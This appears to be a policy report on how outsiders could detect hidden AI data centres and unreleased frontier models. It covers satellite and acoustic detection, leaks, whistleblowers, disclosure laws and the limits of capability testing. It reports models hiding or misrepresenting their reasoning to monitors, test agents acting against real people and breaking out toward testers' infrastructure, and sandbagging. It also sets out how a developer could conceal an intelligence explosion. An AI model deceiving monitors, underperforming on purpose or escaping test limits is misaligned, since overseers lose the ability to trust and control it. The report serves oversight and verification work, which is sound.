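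Once running, such a cluster would be hard to spot. Dividing its waste heat by the heat capacity of the water that flows past gives an estimate of the warming. If 200 MW goes into a stream 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming to 0.3°C, which is within normal variation at the surface. Most open coastal water moves faster than that. In a lake or sheltered bay, the water would warm by about 0.7 to 2.4°C, which a satellite has a better chance of measuring.

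Listening works a little better. The transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. A floating microphone could pick this up from roughly 5 to 20 kilometres away, which usually means placing it inside the other country's territorial waters. It would also pick up the same hum from ships, wind farms and pumping stations, so searchers would probably have to send a sonar vehicle over the site to confirm a find.

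The project is easiest to detect during construction. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle power cables this large. Satellites can follow these ships, including any that turn off their position transmitters, and can watch the few shipyards able to build the pods. This check would miss any cable laid before monitoring began.

Repairs would then create more chances to notice the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Common repairs involve unplugging a connector by hand or cleaning dust off a fibre. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would take a lot of money and time. Teague and colleagues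 conclude that this kind of site would be a much harder way to cheat than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. This is only mildly reassuring, because the easier options remain.

### Signals and human sources

Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, reveals little about a training run because the chips exchange their huge amounts of data over cables inside the building. Only occasional downloads and uploads cross the site boundary, and the operator can cut the outside connection entirely. Sensors that detect the vibration of fans and compressors may help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are useful only for checking sites already under suspicion.

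Conversations about the project may reveal more than its data traffic. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) describes how a state could protect these conversations by using AI to generate ten convincing fake telephone calls for every real one worth intercepting. An informant might know which call was real without knowing what the callers said.

Informants can also reach computers that have no network connection and can report what leaders intend. Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, expects informants to become more valuable for these reasons. He adds that many people who work on AI have doubts about it, which recruiters can use. But most intelligence officers have no training in AI and may not recognise a valuable remark. Cameras and automated tracking also make secret meetings more dangerous.

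Mulligan argues about how intelligence services should adapt, and gives no figures for how often informants find secret sites. But he gives a strong reason to expect more false alarms: an official who wants money can now have a language model invent a plausible secret project, with organisation charts and photographs. An analyst should therefore assume a higher false-alarm rate for an uncorroborated informant, and also remember that a small site employs few people who could talk.

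### What treaty proposals would add

Several groups have proposed international limits on AI development, along with ways to check that states obey them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and six include satellite surveillance. Wasil and colleagues (2024) add inspections of chip factories and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025) have the longest list, with up to a hundred measures, and are the only ones of the eight to include vibration sensors and similar instruments.

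Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two tasks: finding hidden data centres, and accounting for everything that happens inside known ones. They propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. The technical layers mostly need access to the chips, so finding a hidden site depends mainly on the human ones. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

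Some of the technical layers also need years of development, while the human ones could start with little preparation. Until inspectors have access to chips, planners have to rely on roughly the evidence that exists today.

Some proposals set limits far below what satellites can check. A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. This could work for new chips, because inspectors could follow each one from the factory to a monitored building. It would be harder for chips sold before the agreement, because someone would have to use the methods above to find any that a state did not declare.

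### The comparison with secret nuclear sites

Iran's uranium enrichment plants are the usual precedent for a covert state project. Iran began building the plant at Natanz around 2000, and an Iranian opposition group exposed it in August 2002. Iran said it started work on a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2007, although inspectors found signs of earlier activity. The American, British and French leaders revealed it in September 2009. Both plants were exposed at least two years after construction began, but before they had started enriching uranium.

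The precedent doesn't show that the world will hear about a secret AI project within two or three years, before it does any harm. As with the secrets in cryptography, the known cases probably understate how long a secret can last.

However, governments may know about a hidden facility long before the public does. American officials said in 2009 that they had been watching Fordow for years. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* makes a similar point about Chinese missile silos that outside analysts found in commercial images. The US military had probably known about the silos long before, and may have kept quiet to protect its sources. The detection lag is therefore shorter for an intelligence agency than for a hospital or a bank, which may hear nothing until the agency discloses what it knows.

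Nuclear plants are also easier to recognise. They need uranium and specialised centrifuge parts, and international inspectors have a legal right to visit declared sites and take samples that can reveal enrichment. Companies buy AI chips by the million, and no inspectors have a comparable right to inspect them.

Timing is the most important difference between hidden enrichment plants and hidden data centres. After Fordow became public, governments had more than two years before it began enriching uranium. A data centre can start training a model as soon as its chips work. If the project copies the finished weights elsewhere before anyone reaches the building, destroying the site would leave the model intact.

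### From a suspected cluster to a training run

Suppose a satellite image shows enough cooling equipment for a 13 MW facility. To judge whether this matters, an analyst needs to know how long the site would take to train a dangerous model.

The first step is to estimate the number of chips from the facility's power use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a facility typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. A facility using about 13 MW would therefore have 10 MW for its computers, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

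An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. Real training runs fall short of this because chips wait for data and for one another, so the analyst assumes 40%. The training time in days is then

C / (N × R × u × 86,400)

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, R the operations per second for each chip and u the fraction of that rate in actual use. The number 86,400 converts seconds to days. For C, the analyst takes 10^26 operations, a total that the largest known runs probably passed in 2025. The site would need about 290 days.

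This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. That implies a rate per chip about three times the analyst's, which would require lower-precision arithmetic. At that rate, the suspected site would finish in about 90 days.

Newer chips shorten the time further because they do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and has 237 MW for its computers, or about 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and finish the original calculation in about 130 days. Cooling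 equipment reveals how much heat a site produces, so the amount of computing that fits below the satellite limit grows with every generation of chips.

### Known buildings and better algorithms

A complete map of the world's data centres would not show which models they hold. The Omaha site is publicly known, and at the analyst's rate it could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as speculative. If a company trained an unannounced model at such a site, the building would look the same from above. Physical searches are therefore mainly useful for finding projects that hide their facilities.

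Better algorithms create a different problem, because they reduce the computation needed for a given ability. The table applies the analyst's assumptions to smaller totals:

| H100-equivalents | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 80 years | 8 years | 290 days |

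If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, a project that wants it within a year needs a site large enough for satellites to find, unless someone disguises it. Once better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, a 1 MW site is enough, and it could pass for a hotel from outside. After another tenfold cut, the cluster would fit in a shipping container. An analyst who judged that satellites would probably reveal a covert project has to lower that probability as algorithms improve, even if the satellites are as good as before.

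A small project is still at a disadvantage, because developers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final run, and the table leaves the experiments out. The AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the computing power for research, the rapid phase of AI progress would take about six times as long, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8 times. According to Astral Codex Ten, its forecasters calculate that a state with the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But that assumes the rest of the world limits the spread of better algorithms, which a covert project can copy far more easily than it can obtain chips. A state that steals a finished model can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to use it.

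## Learning what developers have not released

A data centre running an unreleased model looks the same from the outside as one serving customers, so outsiders depend mostly on information from the company itself. This may be an announcement, a leaked document, an employee's account, a published result that no public model could have produced, or a legally required report. In 2026 these sources made it clear that stronger models existed, but revealed much less about what those models could do.

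### Announcements and denials

An announcement is good evidence that a model exists, but the developer chooses when to announce. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the model's system card. It released the model in March 2023, so GPT-4 was undisclosed for about seven months. Such delays have ordinary causes. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO dampens expectations of radically improved AI models* notes that fine-tuning and safety testing often take several months.

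Denials are harder to use. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the models in its labs were "not that far ahead of what the public has access to for free". Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, took this as confirmation that the technology had plateaued. But OpenAI released an early version of o1 that September, and the finished o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o. Murati's statement may have been accurate when she made it, since much of o1's training could have happened over the summer. Marcus's mistake was to treat a description of one moment as a forecast. Outsiders also had no way to check Murati's statement.

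In late 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### The Mythos leak

In March 2026 outsiders learned of a major model by accident. Anthropic's content management system made uploaded files public by default, which exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that these included draft blog posts announcing a finished model, Claude Mythos. According to the drafts, it was larger than Anthropic's Opus models, scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was well ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities.

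After Fortune broke the story, Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing Mythos with selected customers and called it "a step change". It officially announced the model in April. At the end of that month, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) still described a model so powerful that its maker would not release it to the public, apparently meaning Mythos.

The leak came from a wrong setting, so an order to keep quiet would not have prevented it. Accidental leaks are therefore partly independent of deliberate ones, and an analyst gains something by watching for both. But these files existed only because Anthropic was preparing to tell the public. The two leaked versions of the post were nearly identical apart from the model's name, which suggests that the company was still choosing one. A developer that planned to keep a model secret would have no such drafts, so this kind of leak is likely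 to reveal a model awaiting launch but much less likely to reveal a secret one. Even with Mythos, outsiders learned of the model only a few weeks before the announcement.

A leaked draft is also easy to forge. What made this one convincing was Anthropic's confirmation.

### Employees who speak out

Staff can reveal what developers have not announced. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two other Anthropic researchers went public with similar fears. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. These warnings are strong evidence of what insiders fear, but they don't identify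 a hidden model or what it can do.

Mills' article of 24 November is closer to what a planner needs. It draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, the developers may not know everything their models can do. Mills also writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, which gives planners a rough upper limit.

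Neither company denied having such models. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". These responses make the central claim more credible, but the sources are anonymous and gave no test scores that would show whether a model can do a particular task T. The two dozen sources are also not fully independent, because they work at only two companies and colleagues hear the same internal arguments. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* repeats Mills' findings, so an analyst should not count it as separate evidence.

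Some insiders could gain from exaggeration, since rumours of a powerful model may raise the value of their shares. Coxon anticipated this suspicion and wrote that the warning was not a marketing stunt. A reader commenting on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, suggests that a developer could also spread false leaks so that people ignore the true one when it comes. Such a campaign would raise the false-alarm rate of every later report. Another comment suggests that to overcome it, a whistleblower would need the model's research output, logs of its unsupervised work, or a large amount of internal correspondence.

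The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids AI developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But these protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. An engineer who trains models, or anyone who talks to a journalist, has to rely on other laws.

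### Results beyond any public model

A developer can also reveal an unreleased model by publishing work the model helped produce. In October 2026 OpenAI released proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, which an unreleased model had helped generate. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mills reports that the mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude.

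A proof is very hard to fake because mathematicians can check it without trusting the company, but the company can more easily distort its account of how the proof was produced. People may have contributed more than the company admits, or a public model may have been enough, given a very large computing budget. An analyst can test the second possibility by giving the problem to the best public models with as much computing as the budget allows. The test should use models trained before the proof appeared, since later ones may have been trained on it. If those models fail repeatedly, that is strong evidence of a hidden system.

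Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a model much stronger than its public ones. The analyst also estimates a 30% chance that a developer with such a model would have published a result of this kind by now, and a 2% chance that a developer without one would have produced it using a public model and a lot of human help. Seeing such a result raises the probability that the stronger model exists to 94%, while seeing none lowers it only to 42%. The absence of a result is weak evidence because a developer with such a model may choose not to publish.

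The proofs also show mathematical ability, which differs from the ability to stay in control of a power grid's systems for a week. A planner can treat the proofs as a sign that general ability has risen, but needs other evidence about T.

### What the law makes developers report

A legal duty to report could reveal models that a developer would prefer not to mention. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, April 2025) said there appeared to be no rules for the use of advanced AI inside the companies that build it. The paper examined more than 20 legal texts and considered how some of them might already cover such use if read in particular ways. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that mention internal use directly.

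Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to see them.

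Several kinds of hidden model could escape this duty. The law doesn't require the summary to list models or give their test scores. It counts a model as "frontier" only if its training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations, so a model trained with less is exempt, however capable it is. The duty also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes a laboratory that works in secret and sells nothing. And the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, an exception that might cover a secret government project.

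SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only when they make the model available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation. They don't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian law. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The office may pass these summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to forward incident reports and employees' reports, but doesn't mention forwarding the summaries.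 This difference could matter to a defender outside both offices, who depends on someone forwarding the information.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to report how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. The paper proposes a list of questions, and one of its four priorities is how an internal model's abilities differ from those of public models. A regulator who received an honest answer would learn most of what analysts try to infer from leaks.

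The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps select those partners so that some defenders get the model early. If a developer never plans to release a model, there is no release date from which to count the 30 days. The test would also miss a model that is dangerous only in biology, because it measures only cyber capabilities.

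The administration completed the framework's details around the beginning of August but has not published them. The public doesn't know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, as Fortune (2026) reported that month. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents on 1 September and argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the process has no legal basis. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). There is a reasonable case for some secrecy because, as The Next Web points out, a published framework would tell sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. That argument is stronger for keeping test questions secret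 than for withholding a list of participating companies.

| Rule | Who receives information | What they receive | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries, usually quarterly, and incident reports within 15 days | Model names and scores, unless the developer adds them |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and any agencies it informs | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as in California |
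| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Reports on how developers use each model, and on serious incidents | Details of internal use that the developer leaves out |
| US voluntary framework | Federal agencies and selected partners | Early access to models, if the developer agrees | For the public, the thresholds, covered models and partners |

Hospitals, banks and local utilities do not receive the state or EU reports directly, and even the regulators can rarely check them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate the danger of its internal models, but they think it has little incentive to, because its written statements could later be used against it. That risk may deter outright lies, which SB 53 forbids. But California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size, and an incomplete summary is much harder to punish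 than a false one.

Outside testers can help reveal what developers have not released. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026 and published a risk report comparing them. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says the US government's testing centre has stopped publishing its research. State reporting rules may also change. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write these rules into federal law and then override the states.

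### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Speed | Reliability | Ease of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Slow, and the developer picks the date | High on existence, lower on ability | Easy to exaggerate, and a denial is hard to check |
| Leaked document | Weeks ahead of the announcement for Mythos | High once the developer confirms it | Easy to forge, but not with a confirmation |
| Staff testimony | Potentially within days | Good on existence, vague on ability | Easy for one anonymous person, harder for many named ones |
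| Result beyond public models | Whenever the developer publishes | High for the ability shown, if public models fail | Hard to fake the result, easier to hide human help |
| Legal report | Up to three months on a quarterly schedule | Uncertain, since few outsiders can check | Easy to leave things out, though false statements are illegal |

An analyst can combine channels that have different weaknesses. Testimony that a much stronger model exists, together with a mathematical proof that no public model can produce, is better evidence than either alone, but two announcements from the same company are no better than one. No channel is both quick and precise about a model's ability, so the analyst also needs to estimate how far ahead an unreleased model is likely to be.

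### Estimating the hidden gap

The best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, have been rising by about 14 points a year. If companies hold their leading models for six months before release, the best internal model today is about as good as the best public model will be in six months. The gap between today's best internal and public models is then the yearly rise multiplied by the holding time in years, or about 14 × 0.5 = 7 points.

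This calculation assumes that internal progress is as fast as public progress. If AI research has recently accelerated inside the companies, the public trend won't show it until the new models come out. The last column supposes that progress has doubled during the holding time:

| Holding time | Gap at 14 points a year | Gap at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
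| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 7 months, as with GPT-4 | 8 | 16 |
| 12 months | 14 | 28 |

The holding time should be measured from when the model reaches roughly its final ability. Training after pretraining can add a great deal, so a model that has only been pretrained may be little better than the public ones. The holding time should end when any developer releases an equally good model, since a rival's release can also close the gap with public models.

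Progress also comes in steps. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each 7 points better than the last, and holds each one back for three months before releasing it. The gap between its best model and its best released model is then 7 points for half the year and zero for the other half, so the average gap of 3.5 points never matches the actual gap.

A planner can convert the gap into time. Suppose T becomes feasible 10 points above the best public model. At 14 points a year, public models will reach that level in about 37 weeks, but an internal model 7 points ahead will reach it in about 11. Anyone who waits for a public release finds out 26 weeks late, a lag equal to the holding time. If T needs only 5 more points, an internal model may already be able to do it.

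The hardest assumption to defend is that 7 points on a general index correspond to an equal amount of progress on T. A model may improve greatly at mathematics but very little at deceiving a grid operator. Mills' article adds another uncertainty, because if companies decide never to release some models, the holding time has no upper limit and the 7-point estimate will be too low.

### Could a developer keep rapid progress secret?

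*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which the gap grows very quickly. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay argues that a company might manage to hide one, which it considers somewhat unlikely but plausible and concerning.

A company has less reason to sell its best models to the public if they are most valuable as researchers. Keeping them secret could also discourage rivals from speeding up their own work, make theft less likely and prevent a worried government from intervening. The government might also want secrecy, for military reasons.

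Fewer people at the company would then need to know about the project. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, while other employees moved to unrelated projects. The company can record everything an AI worker reads and writes, erase its memory and keep it from leaving the building. It can also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing. Outsiders would not learn of the project from its computers either, because internal agents run in the same kind of data centre as customer services, and the company would have built most of its capacity before the explosion began.

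Staff at the leading companies talked in 2026, both publicly and through Axios, so secrecy there is clearly far from complete. But this is weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, which leaves many people who know what is happening. As that share rises, fewer people will be in a position to leak. AI systems can also expose secrets through their actions. An unreleased model was behind the Hugging Face hack, which drew worldwide attention to the model.

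The essay also concedes that employees might speak out and be ignored. People hear so many inflated claims about AI that "our model is massively speeding up research" could sound like advertising. The author expects the public to take a report of actual harm more seriously.

Money is another obstacle to secrecy, because investors usually want to see products and revenue. The essay takes $10 billion to $100 billion as a plausible cost and notes that private investors have paid for projects on that scale, such as a $54 billion natural gas development. A company could also keep selling weaker models to pay for the stronger ones. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 while holding back more powerful models, so investors did not insist on seeing the best ones. But the listing documents it needed to raise capital showed how fast its internal use of Claude was growing.

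Internal use and customer use look the same from the air, but a company's accounts can separate them. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their computing for running models goes to internal ones. A sudden rise would be a useful sign that a more capable system exists, although it could also push rivals to speed up.

Competition might deter developers from keeping models secret. In the comments on the essay, a reader argues that a small lead is worth less when there are rivals, since cheaper models can do much of the same work, and doubts that a sudden jump is likely. The author replies that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside if new releases came no more often than before. So far, competition seems to have encouraged companies to show what their unreleased models can do, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their proofs,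 but it has not forced them to release those models.

Foreign spies might also find out, which would make secrecy less useful to a government. Successful espionage rarely becomes public, so the events of 2026 are little help in judging this objection. Even if spies did find out, a foreign intelligence service would have little reason to warn the hospitals and banks that need to prepare.

The speed of an explosion is the biggest obstacle to noticing it in time. If credible leaks arrive at a steady rate of one a year, the chance of at least one during a three-month explosion is only 22%. At one a month, it is 95%. The staff disclosures of 2026 suggest a rate in between, at least while people still do most of the work. A quarterly report to California might not arrive until the three months were over.

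## Testing whether a known model is more capable than it appears

Leaks and legal filings can reveal that a model exists, but someone still has to find out what it can do. The most direct way to discover an unrecognised system is for testers with access to try the model on task T, though this works much better for confirming an ability than for ruling one out.

### Why a score is a minimum

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test did not draw that ability out. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out the best a model can do.

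*Elicitation* means trying to bring out that best performance. It includes writing better instructions, training the model further on the task, and improving the *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and check its work. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With new scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Newer models may need less help, but the set-up still matters, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

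Testers may also withhold tools that an attacker would have. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used to give agents internet access in some cyber tests because attackers would have it. In August 2026 it reported that a few agents had used this access to act against real people, far outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic also temporarily stopped many tests that use the internet. These precautions were sensible, but testers learn less from restricted tests about what a model could do with open access.

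Too little computing time has a similar effect. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network's research systems in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes), and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

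Some abilities don't appear in scores because nobody tests for them. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that human experts miss and so would not know to test for. A model may also narrowly fail at each part of a dangerous task when tested on the parts separately, but learn what it lacks from the material it reads during the full task.

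Finally, a model may be *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when a prompt told them to, but there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. CMS's summary predates Mythos and Astra.

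A score can also be too high, because models sometimes cheat. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. If such an attempt succeeds, the score no longer measures the intended skill, though the attempt may reveal a different one. Testers have to check how a model succeeded before they treat its score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability.

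### The mathematics of missing a threshold

Developers often set a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how likely testers are to notice when an AI system crosses one.

They place all dangerous abilities on a single scale from mild to severe, and arrange the tests along it. The system's true level is y. It always fails tests above that level, so there are no false alarms. Tests below that level may or may not reveal the ability. A function r, the *test sensitivity*, describes how well the tests detect abilities at each level. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test reveals an ability.

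The probability that this estimate is no higher than some level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between x and the system's true level. The larger the total, the less likely that every test misses.

Bova and colleagues define the bias as the average estimate minus the true level, or E[ŷ] − y. This is negative whenever the tests underestimate the system, although their text calls it positive. If the threshold is y\*, the chance of noticing that the system has crossed it is 1 − F(y\*). When the sensitivity has the same value k at every level, that chance becomes

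1 − e^(−k(y − y\*))

The bias then settles at about −1/k, so doubling the sensitivity halves the error.

One illustration uses a capability scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. If tests are fairly weak at every level, the chance of never detecting the crossing, even once the system reaches 10, is just under 10%. If the tests' sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80%. Testers therefore need good tests for abilities beyond the threshold, because only those tests can show that a system has crossed it.

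### When ability grows between tests

Suppose a developer keeps improving a system, so that its ability rises by one point a month, and it crosses the threshold the day after a test. If k is 0.5 and the next test is three months later, the system will be three points past the threshold by then. The chance of noticing is 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78%. The table compares different tests and schedules, assuming that the tests remain equally sensitive as ability rises:

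| Sensitivity, k | Schedule | Noticed within 1 month | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Quarterly | 0% | 26% | 45% | 11.6 months |
| 0.1 | Monthly | 10% | 26% | 45% | 10.5 months |
| 0.5 | Quarterly | 0% | 78% | 95% | 3.9 months |
| 0.5 | Monthly | 39% | 78% | 95% | 2.5 months |
| 1 | Quarterly | 0% | 95% | 99.8% | 3.2 months |
| 1 | Monthly | 63% | 95% | 99.8% | 1.6 months |

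Bova and colleagues assume that a test which has missed an ability will keep missing it until the system improves. Under this assumption, monthly and quarterly testing are equally likely to have detected an ability by the end of each quarter, and the only advantage of monthly testing is earlier detection.

When tests are weak, improving them shortens the delay far more than testing more often. At a sensitivity of 0.1, switching from quarterly to monthly testing saves about one month on average, while raising the sensitivity to 0.5 saves almost eight. At a sensitivity of 1, switching to monthly testing halves the delay.

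The schedule should also depend on how fast the system is improving. If ability rises by two points a month instead of one, quarterly testers with a sensitivity of 0.5 notice slightly sooner, after 3.2 months on average. But by then the system is 6.3 points past the threshold instead of 3.9. A tester can avoid this by testing after a set amount of improvement, such as a new training stage or a major change in tools, as well as on fixed dates.

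Bova and colleagues also consider how to divide a limited testing budget. Testers who spend it all near the system's estimated level fall further behind, because each estimate is too low and determines where they test next. If they spend it all on the threshold, they can't see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend funding both and starting early, since a late start leaves less time to build the same tests and less knowledge of the trend. They warn that developers competing to release quickly may stop investing in harder tests, and that existing tests work well only until systems become too capable for them.

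Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models now score so close to the maximum that the tests cannot measure further improvement. In the mathematical model, this corresponds to a sensitivity near zero at the top of the scale.

The percentages should not guide real decisions, because nobody has measured r for real tests. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real abilities can't all be measured on a single scale, and a model that cheats can cause the false alarms that the mathematics excludes.

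### Looking for ability that a model withholds

The calculation also leaves out sandbagging, which could make every test less sensitive at once. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (December 2025) evaluated ten detection methods in an *auditing game*, an exercise in which one team prepares models with a hidden property and another team looks for it.

One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the honest ones. Further training was better at bringing out the hidden ability, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough for the underperforming models to show it in full. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was deliberately underperforming.

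Those false positives matter less to a planner than to an investigator. If a little training gives a model a dangerous ability, a thief who steals the weights can do the same training, whether or not the model was sandbagging. A more serious limit is that testers need correct examples to train on, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that none exist for abilities beyond those of humans, such as finding an undiscovered kind of software flaw. The models in the game also underperformed because people had trained them to, and sandbagging with another cause might respond differently.

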